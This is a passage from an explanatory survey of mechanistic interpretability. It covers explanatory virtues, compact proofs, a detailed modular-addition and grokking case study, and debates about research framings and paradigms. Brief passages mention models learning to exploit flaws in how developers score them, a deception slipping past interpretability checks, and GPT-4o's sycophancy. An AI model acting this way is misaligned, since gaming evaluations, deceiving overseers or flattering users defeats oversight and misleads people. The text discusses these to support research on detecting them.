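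Valid explanations can still be bad, like the record of every calculation. To rank them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several philosophical traditions, and consider three the most important:

- Simplicity, which they would measure by how much information the explanation contains or how short a program could produce it.
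- Fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they came up with the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch.

Deutsch's example is a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth makes the testable prediction that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false because Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But the myth was a poor explanation even before anyone checked, because one could swap the characters or their motives and still predict one winter a year. It is much harder to change the explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis and still predict the seasons.

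Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea with a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it raises

log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E

Suppose an account of a circuit gives the observed data, including a failed experiment, a probability of 1/4 and takes 10 bits to state. Its value is log₂(1/4) − 10 = −12. Its supporters then explain the failure by adding that a backup component sometimes takes over. If the addition makes the data certain but takes 6 bits, the value falls to 0 − 16 = −16. If it takes only 1 bit, the value rises to −11. An addition that explains away a failure therefore raises the value only if it increases the log probability by more bits than it takes to state.

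Another virtue, which they call co-explanation, rewards an account that connects several observations. They define it as

log [ P(all the data given E) / (P(x₁ given E) × P(x₂ given E) × …) ]

Suppose someone thinks a model uses the same Texas features to name the state's capital and its largest city, but isn't sure that suppressing them will break either answer. They give each answer a 0.5 probability of failing, but expect both to fail or neither. Their explanation therefore gives a probability of 0.5 to both failing, whereas two unrelated explanations would give it 0.25. If both do fail, the co-explanation is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, which is log 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that circuit research neglects this virtue, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time.

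They also find sparse autoencoders too easy to vary. Researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features with no justification except that the reconstruction wasn't good enough.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs as the most promising method. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. The explanation is good if the minimum is close to the true accuracy and the proof takes little computation.

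Understanding a network can make its accuracy easier to prove. Suppose a network receives two different numbers between 0 and 99 and must pick the larger. Running all 9,900 ordered pairs would prove its accuracy. But suppose someone discovers that the network gives each number a score that doesn't depend on the other number, and picks the number with the higher score. The proof then only requires checking that each number scores higher than the one before, which takes 99 comparisons. If the explanation is slightly wrong, the proof will cover fewer pairs, and if it is badly wrong, there may be no useful proof.

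This method handles the exact copy well, because running the model on every input is the long proof that a good explanation is supposed to shorten. Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that more faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and better guarantees. But nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, so the method can't yet settle arguments about Claude. It also doesn't test control directly.

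### Whether the virtues lead to the truth

The framework can rank explanations, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. Its proposers admit that researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. The proposers rate the methods on a three-grade rubric, and other people might grade differently. They also accept that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee its safety.

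An explanation's virtues are useful only if they point towards the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of the claim that they do, using the no-miracles argument, which philosophers usually apply to science as a whole. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at each layer, including under intervention, it would be a miracle for that explanation to be completely wrong.

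The XOR experiments challenge this argument. Méloux's team found tens of thousands of interpretations that matched a small network's activations, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has only one ideal explanation. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching the network on all of them is not surprising. The argument is stronger when an explanation keeps succeeding on varied inputs and interventions in a large model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run in practice may give much weaker evidence than this.

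Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and would allow different divisions for different purposes. Their position leads to much the same experiments as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, but the two differ when two accounts pass every test. Williams and colleagues could then keep both accounts, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi would have to think that at least one is not quite right.

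### Combinations that are hard to pass by luck

Suppose there are 1,000 wrong explanations of a network, and each passes a yes-or-no test half the time. If the tests are independent, about one wrong explanation survives ten of them:

1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1

A test with 50 equally likely results eliminates wrong explanations much faster. After two such tests, the expected number of survivors is

1,000 × (1/50)² = 0.4

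Predicting that the model will say "Sacramento" is a better test than predicting only that its answer will change. But when explanations lead to the same predictions on every ordinary input, as they did for the XOR network, only an intervention can distinguish them.

The best protection against luck is therefore to combine prediction with control. Researchers should say beforehand what an intervention will change, what it will leave alone, and where else the same change should have no effect. Someone else should choose the prompts. Someone who found a polite direction by trial and error would probably fail this test, because they can't predict what else the direction will change. A proposed location could also fail if the only evidence for it is that editing there worked, since Hase's team found that edits succeed almost anywhere.

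An exact copy of the network would reliably pass a prediction test. To exclude copies, researchers must also require the description to be short enough for a person to work out the prediction without running the network. De Regt's condition is useful here, and compact proofs involve a similar requirement that a computer can check.

Luck can still come back in through the choice of settings. A researcher who steers a model usually has to pick a layer and a strength. If a wrong explanation has a 2% chance of producing the predicted answer at any one setting, and the researcher tries eight independent settings, the chance that at least one works is

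1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

This is a realistic concern because Ameisen's team usually chooses the layers with the largest effect. A simple remedy is to choose the settings using half of the prompts and test the prediction on the other half.

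## One small network judged by all three standards: modular addition

Interpretability researchers have studied few networks as closely as a small transformer that adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113, written (a + b) mod 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and dividing 150 by 113 leaves a remainder of 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does modular addition. Other researchers have since revised their account and tried to explain the result, so there is now enough work to judge the case by the standards of biology, physics and engineering.

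### Memorising first, generalising later

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda's team trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. By about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data) it had memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delay grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

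The team also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the network keeps large weights only if they reduce its error enough to offset the shrinking. Without weight decay or a similar method, the network never generalised.

### Adding by turning around a circle

Picture a dial with 113 marks. If you turn it by 100 marks and then by 50, it stops at mark 37, so the dial takes the remainder automatically. The network represents each number a as a position on such a dial, using two coordinates:

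cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

Here k is the frequency, the number of times you go round the circle while counting from 0 to 113. To add the two turns, the network multiplies coordinates and combines the products by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

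When c is the right answer, every cosine in the sum is 1. The network that Nanda's team studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the scores would be very close together. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is only 0.0015. Choosing a different single frequency doesn't widen it. With k = 14, the best wrong answer is off by 8 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of the 113 steps in a full turn.

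At k = 35, however, an answer off by 8 scores −0.990, so adding the two waves almost cancels that rival. The best wrong answer is now off by 16 and scores 1.955 against 2. Adding a third wave at k = 52 lowers that one too. If every frequency has equal weight, the margins are:

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Margin | Margin per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
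| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.534 | 0.18 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.590 | 2.410 | 0.48 |
| all 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 | 1.01 |

There are only 56 different frequencies because k and 113 − k give the same cosine.

The network exponentiates its scores to turn them into probabilities, so the gap between two scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose it multiplies all its scores by 10. With one frequency, the right answer is then only 1.6% more likely than the next most likely answer, since e^0.0155 ≈ 1.016. With the five frequencies, it is nearly 30 billion times more likely. To get the same margin from one frequency, the network would have to scale up its scores by a further factor of more than 1,500, which would take larger weights, and weight decay penalizes those.

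### The anatomy and its variants

A biologist would find this an unusually complete anatomy. The formula for the scores explains 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million numbers, one for each combination of a, b and c. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the scores except the five frequencies, the network's error fell by 70%. When they instead removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry those frequencies (a cosine and a sine for each), the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The account is less clear for 79 of the 512 neurons, which did not closely fit a formula with a single frequency.

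The team trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All of them used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. So far the networks resemble members of one species that differ in small ways.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found larger differences. They trained similar transformers on addition mod 59 and called the method of adding angles the clock. When they fixed the attention so that the network always drew equally on both numbers, it averaged the two positions on the dial instead of adding the angles, a method they called the pizza. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum from the line.

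This method has a weakness that is easy to see on an ordinary clock face. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formulas, the pizza has an extra factor:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

With k = 1 and two numbers 30 apart, the extra factor lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.027. The network compensates by using several dials with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one dial left and 91.4% with three.

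The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. In networks with ordinary attention, Zhong's team found the clock, so Nanda's description of his own network still holds. They also trained many networks with attention of varying strength. The networks mostly used the pizza method below a certain strength and the clock method above it. That threshold was higher in wider networks. Some networks may have combined the two methods.

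Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The strict test for a circle may explain part of these low rates, but some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They base their account of it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities, but only 10 fits both.

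Because 113 is prime, it offers no exact clues of this kind, and the team propose that networks use approximate ones instead. A neuron with frequency 14 responds most strongly to sums that are close together when you count in steps of 8, such as 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. A neuron with another frequency responds to a different group that also includes 37. Only the right answer belongs to all the groups. In networks of one to four layers, the researchers could replace the neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use the frequencies that gave exact clues.

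Whether this overturns the distinction between clock and pizza depends on what the description is for. The shared method covers more networks, but someone who knows only that method cannot predict that a particular network will have low confidence when adding numbers on opposite sides of the dial. A biologist would want both descriptions, as well as an account of the networks without circles. Ideally, these would form something like a field guide for identifying the mechanism in any network trained on this task and describing how it varies. Zhong's team made a start with two measurements that automatically sort networks into clocks and pizzas.

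### Why the network uses waves

A physicist would ask why training produces waves, since a network could solve the task in many other ways. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that waves give the largest margin for a given total size of weights. An earlier theorem showed that the best solutions approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on weights becomes very small. For a simplified network with one layer of neurons that square their input, Morwani and colleagues proved that in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears.

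The last row of the table gives a rough idea of why using every frequency is best. For any wrong answer, the 56 cosines add up to exactly −0.5, so no wrong answer scores close to the correct one, and the margin per frequency is more than double what it is with the five frequencies.

Yet Nanda's network used only five frequencies. The theorem applies to a different kind of network, one with no attention and at least 4 × 112 = 448 neurons, trained on all the pairs. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one layer of neurons and fixed input representations learn about half as many frequencies as the modulus, as the theorem predicts. Networks that learn their input representations or have a second layer of neurons learn only a handful. The researchers say they don't know why.

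They did derive how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds m waves with randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ its margin exceeds δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right side is 3.9, so four waves are enough for an even chance of a margin above 0.4. For a modulus of a million, it takes only 12. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. This is the closest thing to a law in the whole case, because it relates two measurable quantities and holds across several network designs.

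A theorem about the best solution does not explain how training reaches it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 paper, the derivation starts from a simplified network and expresses each neuron's weights as waves. Apart from an error term, training pushes the neuron's output weight for answer j in proportion to

sum over k of α(k)² × cos(2πkj/p + 2φ(k))

where p is the modulus, α(k) is the strength of frequency k in the neuron's input weights, and φ(k) is where its wave starts. The strength is squared, so a frequency that begins twice as strong gets four times the push. This helps to explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency.

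Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict the order in which the frequencies appear. They study networks whose weights all start close to zero. The error of such a network stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, each time because a group of neurons has learned something new. While the error is flat, each inactive neuron slowly turns towards whatever the network still gets wrong. Its utility U measures how well its output matches that remaining error. For neurons that square their input, if U stays constant, the time before a neuron becomes active is

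t = (1/s − 1) / (3ηU)

where s is the neuron's starting size and η is the learning rate. With s = 0.01, η = 1 and U = 0.1, this gives 330 units of time. With half the utility, it takes 660. For modular addition, the theory predicts that the frequencies appear one after another, starting with the one that has the largest Fourier coefficient, a measure of how much of a signal a given wave accounts for.

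### Predicting the delay

Kunin and colleagues average the error over all possible inputs, so their theory has no unseen pairs and cannot explain why a network memorises first. Nanda's team approached the delay from the other side, using what they knew about the finished circuit to follow it during training. They defined two progress measures:

- The restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its scores. It falls as the circuit forms.
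- The excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the training error, so the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the network's ordinary error on seen and unseen pairs hardly changed. From then until about epoch 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the error on unseen pairs dropped. So the circuit had formed well before accuracy jumped, which happened when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

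*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks without attention and describes grokking as sharpening an algorithm that was already there.

This explains the delay, but Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen. Their five networks differed only in their random starting weights and all finished memorising at about epoch 1,400, but the circuit formed at different times. Researchers also have to agree on what counts as a delay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires accuracy on unseen pairs to pass 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%.

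The delay before generalising depends on the amount of training data. Nanda's team saw a delay when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. They suggest that memorising becomes more complex as the number of training pairs grows, while the circuit's complexity stays the same. If the circuit were as complex as memorising 3,000 pairs, training would favour it at 30% of the data (3,831 pairs) but not at 20% (2,554 pairs).

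But that count doesn't transfer to another modulus. With a modulus of 401, networks trained on 10% of the pairs, about 16,000, memorised them and never generalised. What the circuit requires must therefore depend on the modulus, or something else must matter too. The threshold also seems to depend on the network and how it is trained, since *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) produces the delay with only 20% of the pairs mod 97.

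A physicist would be satisfied by a formula that uses the modulus, the share of pairs used for training and the strength of weight decay to predict the range of epochs in which a network will generalise. The formula should work for a modulus not used to derive it. Failing to find one would not count heavily against a physics of deep learning, because Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of larger ones.

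### What the knowledge was good for

Nobody needs a neural network to add numbers mod 113, because one line of code does it perfectly. An engineer would therefore treat the problem as a proxy task and ask whether the methods used to interpret the network are useful elsewhere.

Larger models sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, including unwanted ones such as exploiting flaws in how developers score them. Nanda's team wanted measures that change smoothly beforehand and could serve as a warning. Their progress measures rise or fall before the jump, but to compute them, the team needed to know the five frequencies, which they found by analyzing the trained network. They mention a version that would work during training, which tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect, though it still requires knowing that the network will use waves.

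Deleting the unused frequencies improved the network only slightly, since it already answered almost every pair correctly. The knowledge had a more impressive use in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, which describes networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40%. The researchers recovered a nearly correct algorithm by extracting the starting points of the waves from these networks and building idealised versions, which scored 95.8%.

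The idealised versions also contain what the researchers already knew about the task, and that knowledge may explain part of their success. One check would be to build idealised versions from untrained networks in the same way; these should fail. Ordinary addition also scores higher than 95.8%, so the result would matter more for a task that nobody can already program.

Because the answer is known, modular addition is also convenient for testing other ideas. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) examines whether transformers are easier to understand when their weights can take only two or three values. These transformers learned wave-based algorithms similar to those of ordinary transformers and were, if anything, harder to interpret.

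An engineer would be more satisfied if someone used a progress measure to forecast an ability in a large model before any test could detect it, and the forecast was better than one based on the model's ordinary error. None of these studies does this.

### From 12,769 inputs to a language model

Several advantages of this case disappear in large models. Nanda's team could check every input. They also had a clear idea of what a correct algorithm would look like, because mathematicians have long used waves to study remainders. Their network had only one task and one circuit, but even so they needed a great deal of manual work.

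Even similar tasks lack some of these advantages. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) covers other calculations with remainders, some of which have no known algorithm for researchers to look for. The best progress measure also changes with the task. For addition it is how few frequencies dominate the weights, and for multiplication it is whether the waves are mostly sines or mostly cosines.

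A moderate change in attention or width was enough to switch the network between the clock and pizza mechanisms, while its accuracy stayed at 100%. Developers change such settings with every new language model, so a circuit that researchers find in one version may be missing from the next, and ordinary tests would not reveal its absence.

Some of this may still carry over. The idea of following a circuit through training does not depend on waves, and neither does the lesson that a mechanism can form long before it affects accuracy. But researchers must first identify the mechanism in the large model, and the small network can be a poor guide to it. For example, adding months is modular addition with a modulus of 12, but Llama-3.1-8B does it by ordinary addition, even though it represents the months in a circle.

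## Whether the three framings compete or divide the work

The three framings could be complementary in principle and still compete for researchers' time in practice. Researchers using any of them can learn something from the small network that does modular addition, and it takes so little compute to train that nobody has to choose between the framings. But in a laboratory with twenty researchers and one commercial model to release, a researcher who spends a month tracing a circuit has a month less for safety tests.

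### One system at several levels

Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for dividing the work. They think people will probably have to study deep learning at three levels, which they call physics, biology and psychology. They identify mechanistic interpretability as the biology, which lies between the other two levels and connects them.

They compare these levels to the ones the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that computes. In the standard example of a cash register, one person can ask what it computes (sums), another what procedure it follows (adding digit by digit and carrying), and a third which cogs or chips carry out the procedure. All three answers can be right, so the person studying the cogs isn't competing with the person studying the arithmetic.

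Simon's group call the analogy rough, and it is, because Marr's questions are all about a finished machine, whereas learning mechanics is mostly about how the machine came to exist.

Engineering is a purpose rather than a level, so it can draw on any of the levels. An engineer might use μP to set a learning rate, a steering vector to suppress a behaviour, or a reworded prompt to settle a question about a model's motives. The levels argument gives physicists and biologists a reason not to compete, but an engineer cannot use it to decide how much of either subject to learn.

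Simon's group also describe what theory and interpretability could give each other. Theory would define the terms that interpretability researchers use and work out when their usual assumptions hold. The group name four such assumptions:

- Features correspond to directions in the activations.
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of a network.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
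- Complex computations are made of simpler ones.

Interpretability research would give theorists phenomena to explain. This would help because theorists have mostly worked with very simplified data, while interpretability researchers often find mechanisms that clearly reflect the structure of the data.

### Training in the role of evolution

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, proposes a more specific link in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra says that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm.

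*Interpretability Creationism*, her 2023 essay in The Gradient, criticises researchers who examine only the finished model. For centuries, she writes, Europeans thought a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was laid in. They would have struggled to see that the bird was being tricked without considering how cuckoos evolved. Similarly, part of a trained network may be a leftover from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a use.

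Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly only to one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the network performed better, which shows that a network can do the task without them. An ordinary trained network may still use these neurons, and removing them might do harm. Saphra describes this as the difference between how a model works and why it works that way. Intervening on the trained network can answer only the "how" question, so researchers need other training runs to answer the "why" question.

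She had to test one of her own explanations this way. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds, and the models fell into groups that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. They suspected that training had trapped each model in its group, but one group might instead have been learning more slowly and on its way to joining the other. In copies saved during training, the models most typical of each group became more firmly attached to it, although some others moved to the better group.

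Saphra does not take Dobzhansky's slogan literally. She accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that people knew what eyes were for long before Darwin. Training history matters most when researchers want to know why a mechanism exists or whether the next model will have it. But that history is hard to get, because companies rarely share copies of a model saved during training, and outsiders see several runs of a large model even less often.

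### One word for two things

The work can divide neatly only if people at different levels mean the same thing by the terms in the results they share. A chemist and a cell biologist mean the same thing by "glucose", but theorists and interpretability researchers use the word "feature" differently.

Theorists and interpretability researchers study the same networks but do not yet mean the same thing by "feature". Theorists use "feature learning" to mean that a network's internal representations change during training, and they can measure this change exactly without knowing what any of the numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers usually mean a pattern that represents something recognisable, such as Texas. A network could therefore learn features in the theorists' sense without anyone finding a recognisable one. Simon's group list the formal definition of features, and its connection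 to the theorists' sense, among the problems they hope to see solved in the next decade.

### Results that crossed over

Some results have passed between the framings anyway. One of the best examples is the induction head, a part of a language model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Tanaka", split into the tokens "Tan" and "aka", an induction head helps the model write "aka" the next time "Tan" appears.

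Interpretability researchers described these heads, and theorists then studied how they emerge during training. According to Potts, the discovery also led to better state space models, which process text with a running summary instead of ordinary attention. The discoveries of waves in modular addition and the circle of weekdays also prompted theoretical work, but neither has been as useful in practice.

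So far, theory has gained more from the exchange than interpretability has. Interpretability has already given theorists several things to explain, while Simon's group describe theory's help to interpretability mostly as something it can and should provide. Many of the studies they cite on how mechanisms form come from interpretability researchers who took up theoretical questions themselves, and theorists explained the waves only after Nanda's team had found them. The levels argument would have better evidence if someone used a calculation about training to decide which mechanism to look for in a language model, and then found it.

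### Competition for people and time

Physicists and biologists draw on somewhat different resources. Many theorists come from physics or mathematics and can do much of their work on small networks. Biologists and engineers compete more directly, because the same people in the same companies could do either kind of work on the same models. The biological approach uses substantial staff and computing power at Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire and Transluce, according to *Interpretability through two lenses*.

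Interpretability also competes with other safety research. Wiblin reports that mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda thinks it is probably too popular compared with other safety work.

Some of the split between the framings is social. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The strictest requires a claim about causes, a looser one covers any study of a model's internals, and another refers to a cultural movement. Researchers from different communities can look like rivals even when their methods are compatible.

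A researcher can combine the framings. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field should judge its insights by whether they lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability. Saphra is a co-author, so she holds both the evolutionary view and a practical one. But researchers have limited time. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare six research orientations, including a pragmatic, an ambitious and a developmental one, and offer a framework for choosing between them, which nobody would need if they could pursue all six.

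### The ambitious and pragmatic camps

The sharpest dispute over how to spend those hours is between researchers who want to understand networks completely and those, now including Nanda, who want partial understanding that is useful soon. He once saw interpretability as having a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance of a medium one. In Wiblin's summary, detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should be a real help, if developers add other safeguards. For a concept of average difficulty, that works out at

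0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

A deception that depended on one such concept would escape notice about one time in five, and more often if the concept was unusually hard to detect.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements, where each message gives a little information and the programmer can stay confused for a long time. A debugger shows the program's internal state and exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

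Nanda gave an example of this second point in the interview. Researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it went on to give train directions to Rome. Even so, the edit may have only added a stronger fact that overrides the original instead of replacing it. If someone mentions the tower and then asks such a model where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Rome." The difference matters if the fact is how to make a weapon, because someone who obtains the weights can remove a suppression much more easily than they can restore deleted knowledge.

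Gao's main evidence that full understanding is possible comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In 2022 researchers traced how an ordinary small model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to". Their circuit had more than 1,500 channels across over two dozen attention heads, and it left out the layers of neurons. Gao's team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

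To check that nothing outside a circuit matters, researchers replace all other activations with averages. Averages over similar sentences about shops and gifts still contain hints, for instance that the next word should be a name. Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test, averaging over general training text, which removes most of those hints.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison slightly favours the new method, because his team built models to be readable while the earlier team had to take the model as it was. Randomly chosen parts of the sparse models are also much less readable than the circuits his team isolated. He does not expect the method to scale to the most capable models. He hopes people could learn how to make a readable GPT-2 from a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

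A sceptical commenter replied that nobody can hold that much detail in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it, which is hard in practice because networks can repair themselves after damage. The commenter did not see how ambitious projects differ from pragmatic work if they aim only to give better-supported answers. The commenter still wanted those projects to continue, and thought the two sides might not disagree much about what to do.

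That seems right about the present, when both camps have funding and Gao thanks Nanda for comments on his draft. The camps would disagree more if they had to choose what to cut. The choice would then depend largely on how soon dangerous systems arrive and how closely they resemble current ones. If dangerous systems arrive in three years and work like today's chatbots, a readable GPT-1 will probably come too late to help.

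The camps do not line up with the three framings. Gao counts both Anthropic's circuit tracing and a mathematical theory of learning as ambitious, and he wants researchers to compete on measurable scores, as engineers do. His scores measure how well an explanation stands in for the network, while the pragmatists' scores measure what someone can do with the explanation. He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of, so for now researchers have to make progress on weaker tests.

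### Potts's replies to sceptics

Some people doubt that either camp is worth funding, and Potts answers their objections one by one. One objection is that networks are too complex to understand. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on harder systems. This is a fair point about how easily researchers can examine networks, but a weaker one about complexity, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside them.

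Other sceptics see AI as engineering and think analysis can wait. Potts compares them to structural engineers who say they do not need models of wind shear. To those who say interpretability has improved nothing, he offers examples besides induction heads. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. Potts also includes careful study of how models track word order, which helped models handle much longer texts. That last example depends on a broad definition of interpretability, and a broad enough definition would include almost any successful analysis.

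Potts concedes the most on safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the long term. He wrote this in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steering experiments on that model are closer to the success story he was missing, though they supplemented behavioural tests rather than replacing them.

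### Whether the field has a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers agree on little and gather facts almost at random. Once it has one, they solve puzzles by agreed methods, which Kuhn called normal science. Results that do not fit the paradigm, called anomalies, build up until the field enters a crisis, and eventually most researchers move to a new paradigm.

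Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions". They say this in defending case studies, since detailed description has led to new concepts in biology.

Three months later, Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has had a paradigm all along, inherited from computational neuroscience and early research on neural networks. The field took from them the idea that many neurons can jointly represent something, and the practice of finding what makes a neuron respond most, which Hubel and Wiesel used in 1959 to study vision. The standard for a good result is also similar. Neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and AI researchers later reported one that responded to Donald Trump.

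According to Sharkey, a first wave of researchers, up to about 2021, showed that networks contain readable structure but struggled to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A second wave explained these neurons by superposition and used sparse autoencoders to deal with them. The autoencoders led to new anomalies, the main one being the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. He thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025.

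His tentative way out is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. If θ stands for all of a network's weights, the method looks for parts that satisfy

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

with as few parts as possible needed for any one input. Suppose a tiny network multiplies one input by 2 and another by 3 and adds the results. Its weights (2, 3) split into (2, 0) and (0, 3), and when the second input is 0, removing the second part changes nothing. Because the parts must add up to the original weights, no mechanism can go missing, as it can with a sparse autoencoder. But a commenter pointed out that researchers might explain many small parts and be left with one large part that they cannot explain. Sharkey does not claim that the method is a new paradigm yet.

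A commenter with a background in neuroscience was not convinced by the resemblance, since scientists in almost every field learn about a thing by turning part of it off. Sharing a method also does not make it a good one. The LessWrong post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes an argument from neuroscience that uses microprocessors as a test case, because people designed them and understand them completely. According to the argument, removing parts of a chip one at a time and watching what fails reveals little about how it is organised. Having a paradigm is little reassurance if interpretability inherited this one.

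Sharkey concedes that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic depends on which larger field it belongs to. He thinks it could well be pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning. When the researcher Adam Shai asked what anyone should do differently, Sharkey doubted that the paradigm question was "very action-relevant".

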